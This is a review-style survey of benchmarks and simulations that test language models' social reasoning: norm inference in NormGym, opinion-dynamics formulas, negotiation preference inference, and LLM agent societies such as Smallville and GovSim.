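NormGym is a grid seen from above, with ten layouts that include a café, a bank and a library. Each episode has six to ten agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. The model controls the newcomer, and a path-finding program moves the residents. On each turn an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving.

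One of 50 norms applies in each episode. They fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange sits top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

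The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. Most residents follow the norm, but at least one ignores it so the newcomer can see violations. A red X marks an offender for one step. At every step, the model receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses an action, and records its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief.

The tests then use the model's last belief, which it can no longer revise. Each norm has three tests in the café and three in a layout the model hasn't seen. The newcomer wears each colour once in each set. The program arranges the starting points and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which means an agent that heads straight for its goal will fail.

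### The permissibility function

Each norm is a function that takes the positions before a move, everyone's actions and the positions afterwards. For each agent it returns 1 if the move is permissible and 0 if it is not. The sanction is one minus that value:

```
sanction = 1 − permissible

joint success = 1  if the newcomer reaches both goals
                   and receives no sanctions
                0  otherwise
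```

The same function draws the red X and grades the test, so the community is unusually consistent. It sanctions every violation and nothing else.

The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. It also loses 5 points for causing a collision and 0.1 for each step.

Joint success has to include reaching the goals because an agent could otherwise avoid violations by standing still. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a conventional reinforcement-learning program for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, it reached all its goals in the café but achieved joint success in only 6.7% of tests. With penalties, it waited on more than half of its turns, its score for reaching goals fell to 10.7%, and its joint success rose only to 8.0%.

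### A seat in the wrong corner

Suppose the norm is that orange sits top left, green bottom left and blue bottom right. The newcomer wears orange and has to take any seat, then leave by the right-hand door. (The norm and the scoring are NormGym's, but the episode is invented.)

The newcomer takes the nearest chair, in the bottom left. The function returns 0 because the newcomer is orange and that region is reserved for green, so the sanction is 1 − 0 = 1. A red X appears. The newcomer gains 10 points for sitting down and loses 20 for sitting in the wrong region.

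NormGym has eight norms about which region people may sit in. If the newcomer knew that one of them applied, it could narrow them down like this:

| What the newcomer has seen | Norms still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All eight |
| Its own X for sitting bottom left | Five: top left only, bottom right only, no bottom left, and two of the three colour schemes |
| A green agent sitting bottom left without an X | One: orange top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

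The newcomer's own violation ruled out three norms, and watching another agent sit down without getting an X ruled out four more. A newcomer who waited and watched could have reached the same answer without breaking the norm, by seeing a green agent sit bottom left, an orange agent top left and a blue agent bottom right, all without getting an X.

The real task is harder because the model doesn't get a list of candidate norms, so it also has to consider norms about doors, timing, queues and anything else.

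The tests would show whether a model had learned only part of the norm. A model that learned only where orange people sit could pass when it was orange but would have to guess when it was green or blue. If it sat in the wrong region and then left by the correct door, it would score 100% for completing the task and 0 for joint success.

### Scores with and without the norm

These are the joint success rates in the café:

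| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result per norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

The four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar layouts, scoring 51.3%, so what it learned was not tied to the café. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

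Li and colleagues report only the best human result for each norm, because they wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which gives about four attempts per norm. If each person either solved a norm or failed, with a 41% chance of solving it, at least one of four people would succeed on about 88% of norms. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

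In the control row, GPT-5.6 Sol is told the norm. A model might fail NormGym because it never works out the norm or because it can't plan a route that respects it, and telling it the norm removes only the first problem. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 84 of the 150 café tests without being told the norm and 14 when told. Most of its failures therefore came from not having the right norm. The difference is largest for queues, where it could follow an oddly shaped line but seldom discovered the shape itself.

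The control doesn't show which part of discovery went wrong. The model could have failed to notice a sanction, forgotten it or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Li and colleagues ran the control on only GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other models may have had more trouble with planning.

A model in the control also receives one clean sentence, whereas the beliefs models wrote themselves were often cluttered. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in each final belief. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote, 43% were spurious, meaning that the norm neither stated nor implied them, and another 29% repeated general task instructions. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described how to join the line and move forward, but added an exit route and several areas to avoid.

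These extra rules don't affect joint success unless they stop the newcomer from reaching its goals. If Ines left Ruth's dinner believing that criticising wine, speaking loudly and mentioning medicine were all forbidden, she would offend nobody at the next dinner, but she would have misunderstood the norm.

### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' beliefs changed. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each belief from 1 to 7 on how closely it matched the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its ratings. These ratings did not affect joint success, which the program calculates.

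The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after other agents complied. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

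In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept this belief until it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

The test's design may explain part of this pattern. The model's written memory covers the last ten steps and up to five of its own older violations. It includes any X the newcomer received, but other agents' marks appear only in the picture, for a single step. A model could therefore lose track of other agents' sanctions more easily than its own. A tester could check this by recording everyone's sanctions in the text.

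Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the 173 moves. There were about three per step, so the model received new evidence against its belief at almost every step.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls belief inertia, in agents that act in simulated environments. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief right after taking an action. When they observed what had happened, the belief became only slightly more accurate, and they based their next action on the old belief.

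### What 173 harmless moves are worth

Bayesian models of learning give a standard for how much those moves should have mattered. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible norm and updates it with every observation:

```
new probability of a norm  ∝  probability of the observation if the norm holds
                              × old probability of the norm
```

Suppose a learner is 90% sure of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken norm but thinks the community overlooks half of all violations. A move the norm forbids would then go unpunished half the time if the norm is real and every time if it isn't, so each unpunished move halves the odds in favour of the norm. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to about 1 to 114 after ten such moves, which puts the learner's confidence below 1%. At three moves per step, this would take about four steps. A learner who knew that NormGym punishes every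 violation would need only one unpunished move to reject the norm.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner of this kind. It joined three experienced agents who picked apples and cleaned a river under five norms. The learner had a list of 68 possible norms and assumed that the others wanted apples but followed shared rules, so when an agent passed up apples in someone else's territory, it could treat this as evidence of a prohibition.

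The learner became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, even though there were no sanctions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. This norm was hard to fulfil because farmers had to run after the cleaner, and the learner's confidence in it reached only about 40%.

The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the community had just one norm, that share was 6%. In one case, the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. It had never observed anyone moving then, but only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

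These results are not directly comparable with NormGym's because the Bayesian learner already had a list containing every true norm and could predict how the environment worked. A language model in NormGym has to think of the right hypothesis before it can test it. The results still show that a learner can infer most norms from compliance, without any sanctions.

Learning from compliance matters most in groups that rarely break their norms. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues note that learning from sanctions works well where sanctions are common but is harder where agents mostly comply.

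### Habits that nobody enforces

A model could also pass some of NormGym's tests by copying whatever the residents do. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the residents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. In some episodes they all used the same exit, and in others they paused after every move.

GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, but its score fell on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the residents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

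This looks better than the result of Wynn and colleagues, whose newcomers copied harmless quirks of speech along with the norm. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers kept copying even when it had one. In one experiment, newcomers could write at most 200 words, and some members of the group had long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers' accuracy and compliance both fell sharply, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the study at inferring norms.

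However, Wynn and colleagues counted how often newcomers copied a quirk, whereas NormGym measured whether they succeeded. A NormGym newcomer that paused after every move could still score 100% by reaching both goals without a violation. The NormGym test therefore shows that the habits usually didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol from succeeding, but not that the model never copied them.

### Small gains from training

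Li and colleagues also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using a separate copy of the model for each family. The training used short questions about a moment in an episode, such as which norm applied, which action was permissible, or whether another agent's move would break the norm.

In the exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9% (guessing would score 50%). But this skill did not carry over to full episodes with unfamiliar norms, where joint success stayed at 0%. Training on both judging and acting worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests).

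Even after training, the model hardly changed its beliefs in response to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more from the training. Still, using short questions to measure norm learning is risky, because a model can answer them well and fail when it has to gather the evidence itself.

### Norms about squares

NormGym's norms concern where and when agents move, stand and sit. The agents don't speak, so they cannot insult, apologise or tease, and nothing they do is equivalent to Daniel's remark about the wine. Only their shirts distinguish them socially, and they have no friendships or grudges that could change what is acceptable.

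NormGym also has no simple obligations, such as a rule that the newcomer must greet people at the door. Some of its norms set a condition on an action, such as visiting a marked area before sitting down, but a newcomer that always waits breaks none of them. In the household stories, simple obligations were harder for GPT-4 than prohibitions.

Sanctions in NormGym are much clearer than in most real groups. The X appears on the offender immediately, where everyone can see it. The prompt includes an explanation of the X and an instruction to infer the norm, so the model doesn't have to detect that a norm exists.

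An arbitrary norm prevents a model from relying on what it has read, which is also a drawback. People who join a new group use what they know about other groups, and tests of familiar norms measure that knowledge more directly. The permissibility function also requires someone to write the norm first, so this method cannot score unwritten norms.

Finally, each community has a single norm that never changes, so a model that has identified the norm by step 50 can stop revising its beliefs without hurting its results. If the café changed its seating norm at step 100, the same model would start breaking the new norm, and the test would show whether it could revise a belief that used to be correct.

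## Opinion and negotiation simulations with computed answers

In NormGym, a program computes the correct answer from a norm. Programs can also compute other social facts, such as what someone will think after hearing their friends' opinions, or how good a deal two negotiators could have reached. Two studies that check language models against such facts include controls that a test of norms also needs, though neither study is about norms. The opinion study separates mistakes in judgement from mistakes in turning numbers into words and back. The negotiation study keeps a conversation fixed while changing one thing about its reader.

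### Two formulas for changing one's mind

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 against formulas that social scientists use to study how opinions spread. Each formula's result counts as the correct answer, whether or not real people behave that way.

In the DeGroot model, from 1974, each person adopts the average of the opinions they hear. The Hegselmann-Krause model, from 2002, adds a confidence bound, ε. People average only the opinions within ε of their own.

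Suppose Ruth, Ines and Daniel rate the wine from −1 (awful) to 1 (excellent). They all hear one another, and each includes their own opinion in the average.

| | Ruth | Ines | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| DeGroot, after one round | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hegselmann-Krause, ε = 0.5, after one round | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Hegselmann-Krause, ε = 0.9, after one round | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
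| Hegselmann-Krause, ε = 0.9, after two rounds | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With ε at 0.5, Daniel's opinion is too far from both women's for him to influence them or be influenced by them, so the disagreement never ends. With ε at 0.9, Ines listens to everyone and Daniel listens to Ines, which brings all three close enough to agree in the next round.

### From a number to a tweet and back

The formulas use numbers and language models use text, so the researchers needed a way to convert between them. Their agents discussed whether a free market or a planned economy is better, in three steps:

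1. **Encode.** A fixed list turns each agent's number into a phrase such as "slightly in favor of". The model then writes a tweet expressing that opinion in the voice of an invented person.
2. **Update.** The model reads tweets from the agent's network and states a new opinion, with instructions to give each tweet equal consideration.
3. **Decode.** The model reads that statement and reports which side it supports and how strongly, which gives a number from −5 to 5.

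A program applied the confidence bound by leaving out tweets from agents whose opinions were too distant, so the test covered how the model averaged opinions but not whether it could choose whom to ignore.

Ju and colleagues define two quantities:

```
inconsistency = average error of the model's answers,
                compared with the formula's answers

sensitivity   = | inconsistency with one prompt
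                  − inconsistency with a slightly different prompt |
```

They measure error both as a distance and as a wrong sign. After one round with ε at 0.9, Ines's opinion should be 0.2, which is 1 on the model's scale. Answers of 3 and −1 are both two points off, but only −1 has the wrong sign.

Each round started from the formula's opinions instead of the model's, so a mistake in one round could not affect the next.

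A model that averaged perfectly could still score badly if it misread the tweets. To check for this, the researchers converted numbers to words and back without an update in between. If a 2 came back as a 4, the error came from the conversion. Their fixed list of phrases worked reasonably well, except near neutral. Letting the model choose its own words for each number worked clearly worse.

### Same meaning, different score

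In one setting with 20 fully connected agents and ε = 0.9, Llama 2's answer had the wrong sign in 11.8% of updates. Most of these errors involved neutral positions, and the model took the opposite side in only 1.7% of updates.

The researchers then tried two other decoding prompts. The original prompt asked whether the author supported a particular system, yes or no, and then how strongly. Wrong signs rose to 44.0% when the prompt instead asked which of the two systems the author supported, and to 49.3% when it asked for a position on the full 11-point scale in a single step.

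The prompts for encoding and updating stayed the same, so the extra errors probably arose when the model read the new opinions, not when it formed them. These errors would still ruin a simulation that passed the decoded numbers on to the next round. But they are weak evidence that the model had become worse at averaging, though a tester who saw only the final score could easily conclude that it had.

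The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two higher figures are 22.9 and 33.0 points wide. In another setting, the first alternative raised the share of wrong signs only from 15.5% to 18.4%. The single-step prompt did badly in all four settings, with 48% to 58% of signs wrong.

Removing line breaks and apostrophes from every prompt had a smaller effect. Llama 3's rate of wrong signs rose in 11 of 12 settings, but the average rose only from 9.0% to 11.8%.

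Ju and colleagues describe the results of the two alternative prompts as worse than random, but random answers in their own baseline had the wrong sign 65.7% of the time in that setting.

The models compare less well with a second baseline, which always answered "neutral". In the same setting, it was 1.1 points from the formula on average, while Llama 2 was 1.2 points away with its original prompts and Llama 3 was 2.1. Opinions in that setting tend to settle near zero, so always answering "neutral" could come close. But this baseline had the wrong sign 69.9% of the time, which is why the study needed both measures of error.

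### What newer models do

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have examined the same problems in newer models, though with different tasks.

Simulated agents are still sensitive to how their prompts are written. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave agents the same strategic persona in different formats and had pairs play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one.

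The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the game's history was presented never moved cooperation by more than 13.8 points. A tester therefore can't assume that a model is robust to a change because another model was, or because the same model was robust to a different change.

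The game has no correct rate of cooperation, so these figures measure change, not error. They also show a limit of scoring one step at a time. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points when it played against fixed strategies, compared with 75.2 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits (2026)* argues that claims about society based on such simulations should be no stronger than checks like these can support.

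*SocioVerse2* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It covers ten classic simulations, including Hegselmann-Krause, in which either the original rules or a language model made the agents' decisions. A score of 1 means a run's group outcomes exactly matched the average of the rule-based runs. GPT-4o scored 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. Separate runs of the original rules scored only 0.911, because they vary by chance.

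The agents in these simulations chose actions in a fixed format, so there was little free text to misread. The main comparison didn't vary the prompt wording. Agents can also make different individual decisions and still produce similar group outcomes.

When agents argue about real controversies, their opinions often depart from the formulas. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The groups usually reached agreement, at about the speed that DeGroot's model predicts. But the model correctly predicted their final stance (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups tended to move against bitcoin and in favour of veganism.

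Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The formulas predicted a group's average opinion with up to 88% less error when they included a fixed opinion towards which all agents drift. A version in which agents ignored one another also did very well, and was the most accurate for several combinations of model and topic. Before concluding that an agent has responded to its neighbours, a tester should check how well its behaviour can be predicted without them.

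The topic may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) used a neutral topic and found that DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly, while Mistral Large matched it least closely.

Misread opinions could also contribute to these departures, because Yazici and colleagues used another language model to score the agents' messages. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, avoided this problem by calculating each model's opinion from the probabilities it gave to the digits of a percentage, rather than from its messages. As a control, Dhayalkar also measured how far the model's opinion drifted when it received no message from another agent.

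Across eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside the range between the agent's own opinion and the other agent's, which averaging cannot produce. The share was still 4% to 38% when counting only moves that went against the model's own drift. These small models therefore depart from averaging even when nobody has to interpret their words.

Testers can also check the translation before they run anything else. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation in which people move house if too few neighbours resemble them. For one agent, a Qwen3.5 model had to use sentences such as "Sky is beautiful" to classify neighbours as similar or different. The researchers first gave four sizes of the model short classification exercises. The two largest passed them all, but the two smallest failed some.

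The full simulation behaved like the original when it included a model that had passed the exercises. This is not very surprising, because every other agent still used the ordinary rule. The exercises are better evidence that the model could perform its role.

### Forty negotiations with a known best deal

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from NormGym's) tested whether language models understand what a negotiating partner wants. Each negotiation was over a job offer or a supply contract, with five issues to settle and five possible outcomes for each.

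Each side had a private table showing how many of its 100 points depended on each issue. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, which made trades possible. On one issue the sides wanted opposite things, on another they wanted the same thing, and the last mattered little to either.

A program can score all 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals and find the Pareto optimal ones. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

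A deal can seem fair and still fail this test, as a smaller, invented negotiation shows. A job candidate assigns 60 points to working from home and 40 to a high salary. The employer assigns 30 points to having staff in the office and 70 to a low salary.

| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 30 + 20 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 |
| Work from home, low salary | 60 + 0 = 60 | 0 + 70 = 70 |

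Meeting halfway is not Pareto optimal because both sides prefer the second deal. To find it, they have to work out that they care about different things.

Two families of models negotiated all 40 scenarios in both roles, under instructions either to describe their priorities honestly or to misrepresent them if they wished. This produced 160 pairs. Li, Chen and colleagues don't name the models, so readers cannot tell how current the results are, and other researchers cannot repeat the study exactly.

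### Better than a random deal?

The agents reached agreement in 154 of 160 negotiations (96.2%), but only one of those deals (0.7%) was Pareto optimal. For comparison, the researchers calculated the average result of picking at random from all the deals both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
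| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Very few acceptable deals are exactly optimal, so the 0.7% figure is less bad than it looks. Joint value is a fairer measure because it gives credit for coming close, and the agents did slightly better than random on it. The last row shows a clearer failure, because both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice this, yet they reached it no more often than chance.

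Dishonesty explains little of this loss. Agents told to be honest lost 19.5% of the joint value, and those free to mislead lost 21.6%. Someone reading the conversations would see competent negotiators who almost always reached a deal, but could not tell how much value they had missed.

### One transcript, different readers

After the negotiations, the researchers froze the transcripts and asked a single model to read each one and report what one of the negotiators wanted. They did this for both sides of all 160 pairs under nine conditions, for a total of 2,880 probes.

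In eight of the conditions, the reader had to name the partner's top priority:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reader is the other negotiator | 51.2% |
| Reader is an outsider | 53.8% |
| Outsider whose payoffs match the partner's | 66.6% |
| Outsider with inverse payoffs | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
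| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

Guessing at random among five issues would be right 20% of the time. A reader who realised that the two sides never shared a top priority could rule out their own and guess right 25% of the time. The model did well above chance but was still wrong about half the time.

The most useful comparison is between the outsiders with matching and inverse payoffs. Both read the same words and offers, so they had the same evidence about the partner. Changing only their own payoffs shifted accuracy by 15.0 points. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model projected its own preferences onto the partner, which gave the right answer when their preferences matched.

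People who know little about someone may reasonably use their own tastes as a clue. But these payoffs gave no information about the partner because the researchers had assigned them, and the transcript contained better evidence.

Most of the 15 points came from higher accuracy when payoffs matched. Inverse payoffs lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with the ordinary outsider, probably because negotiators in the original scenarios already had different top priorities, so projection was misleading there too.

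The same thing could happen in a test about Ruth's dinner. If a model playing Ines is told that Ines hates sweet wine, it might correctly predict that Daniel will hate it too without having learned anything about Daniel. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for characters with similar and opposed preferences.

Tone had a smaller effect than payoffs. To vary tone, the researchers reworded the messages without changing the offers and checked that all the numbers in the text were preserved. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change the model's answer about the top priority, but its estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was about one point higher for a senior partner.

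In the ninth condition, the model had to say what the partner believed about the reader's priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents follow the conversation better than they infer the preferences behind it. However, the same model also supplied the partner's reported beliefs, so part of the match may come from using one model for both roles. Testing a second reader model would help to settle this.

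Knowing what a partner wants may not be enough to reach a good deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiators received their partner's preferences at the start. Their beliefs about the partner were mostly accurate by the middle of the negotiation, but this only weakly affected their strategy. Pairs with above-average accuracy about each other lost 20.0% of the joint value, barely less than the 21.3% lost by the other pairs.

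## Societies of language models in which norms emerge

In the opinion and negotiation studies, researchers had written down a formula or a table of points, so a program could compute the right answers. Other researchers build simulated societies of LLM agents without specifying social rules, so any norm has to come from what the agents say and do to one another.

### A town that runs on sentences

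The best-known of these societies is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). Each agent starts with a one-paragraph description, in plain English, of its job, family and neighbours. GPT-3.5 then generates its actions.

The program records everything an agent sees and does as dated sentences. This record soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program retrieves the sentences with the highest scores:

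```
score = recency + importance + relevance     (each scaled from 0 to 1)
```

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used it. The language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the agent's current situation.

Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions from an agent's last 100 memories, such as that a student called Klaus is dedicated to his research. Park and colleagues call this reflection. The model plans each agent's day in outline and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at 12:00, and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

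If Daniel insulted Ruth's wine in Smallville, the program would add a sentence about it to the memory of everyone nearby. Whether Ines still held it against him a week later would depend on whether the program scored that sentence high enough to include it in her prompt, and on how the model interpreted it. The program doesn't specify that insulting a host's wine gives offence.

Some social facts in Smallville are still easy to check. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. The researchers confirmed each agent's knowledge by finding the conversation in its memory where it had learned of the party.

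Unstated norms caused more trouble. Some agents walked into an occupied one-person bathroom in a college dormitory because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Others entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work but would mean writing the rule by hand.

The agents were also very agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading, and later listed English literature among her interests. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions made the agents this cooperative. A norm might spread in such a town simply because the agents rarely refuse suggestions.

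### Three agents campaign for a norm

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) used Smallville's café to study how norms arise and spread. Ten agents spent two simulated days there. Their descriptions gave them different views on smoking in public, talking loudly and tipping. Three were norm entrepreneurs, agents who campaign for a norm. All three wanted quiet and no indoor smoking, and two also supported tipping.

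The researchers ran the simulation five times. Each run cost more than $500 and took about a week. The same three norms took hold every time, even though the agents had started out split five to five on tipping. By the end of the second day, every agent had adopted the norms against noise and indoor smoking and was following them. The tipping norm took longer to spread.

One of the agents, Carlos, was a habitual smoker. At 9:00 another customer complained about his smoke, and he put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and a norm entrepreneur told him that the café did not allow it. By 9:17 he had accepted the norm, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

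The agents had a lot of help with this. The program prompted them to compare what they saw with their own norms, to look for new norms in their conversations, and to consider their norms when planning and acting. Before an agent accepted a new norm, the language model checked four things:

- whether the norm matched the conversation or thought it came from;
- whether the agent already had it;
- whether it had the right label (what people usually do, or what they ought to do);
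- whether it contradicted the agent's existing norms.

None of these checks depends on whether the agent likes the norm. Carlos's taste for smoking was in his description but wasn't one of his norms, so it couldn't make the new norm fail the last check.

Ren and colleagues chose the campaigners, their opening norms and the procedure for adopting norms. They did not set how fast the norms would spread or whether agents would obey them. A few norms that no agent held at the start also emerged, such as maintaining a healthy environment. But all five runs used the same set-up, so we can't tell from them how much the campaigning mattered compared with the procedure or with the models' training data about smoking in cafés.

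Whether Carlos followed the norm *because* it was a norm is open to interpretation. His reminder to the other smoker is fairly good evidence that he did, since it is a mild sanction. But he may have been doing what the program prompts any agent to do when it sees a conflict with a stored norm.

### Agreeing on a letter

Language models' training covers smoking bans, but it gives no basis for expecting a group to prefer one letter of the alphabet. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) has agents play a naming game. In each interaction, the program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of the same ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five interactions but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

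Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, while groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Even groups of 200 reached agreement.

Most of this follows from a simple strategy. With only two letters to choose from, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A mathematical model of the game, with no language models in it, also ends in agreement.

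It is less obvious which letter becomes the norm. Llama 3.1 agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, choosing M 50.8% of the time. But agents that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences added up until whole groups favoured M. Testing agents without a history would not have revealed this bias.

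The researchers also let groups settle on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on.

This experiment fixes the letters, the points and the pairing, so a program can count how many agents use M. If nearly all of them do, the group has a convention, an arbitrary pattern that suits each member as long as the others keep to it. Calling it a norm is a stronger claim. Nobody disapproves of an agent that chooses Q, and the partner who kept to the convention loses the same 50 points.

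In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the two-letter game with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Groups still reached agreement, but M won only seven of 20 runs, which is consistent with chance. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's move as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, M won all 20 runs, and groups agreed three times as fast. Groups therefore seem to form a convention reliably, but which letter they settle on can depend on how the prompt addresses the model, a detail that is easy to miss when repeating the study.

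### A lake with a known limit

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that they can use up. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, unless fewer than 5 tons are left, in which case the stock never recovers. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

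A program can calculate the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's:

```
2 × (stock − catch) ≥ stock,   so   catch ≤ stock / 2
```

With 100 tons in the lake, five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each take 12, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month they catch everything that is left.

GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in eight of 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did so. Agents that could not talk to one another overused the resource by 22% more than those that could.

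Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. They attribute the improvement to a form of moral reasoning in which an agent considers what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also contained the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the agents a number they had trouble calculating.

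The limit applies to the group's total and doesn't determine a fair share. If one agent takes 14 tons and the other four take 9 each, the total is 50 and the lake is safe. Whether the first agent broke a norm depends on whether the group had one about equal shares, which someone would have to work out from the conversations. Those conversations contain few signs of enforcement. GPT-4-turbo classified only about 1% of the agents' remarks as excuses or punishments.

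In another experiment, four agents had three months to establish cooperation before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Surviving runs fell from eight of 15 to five, which could be chance, but the catches also became much less equal.

In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a lot of fish at first and cut back after the others talked to it. It may have accepted their norm, or it may have understood that it would earn nothing once the fish were gone, and both explanations predict the same catches.

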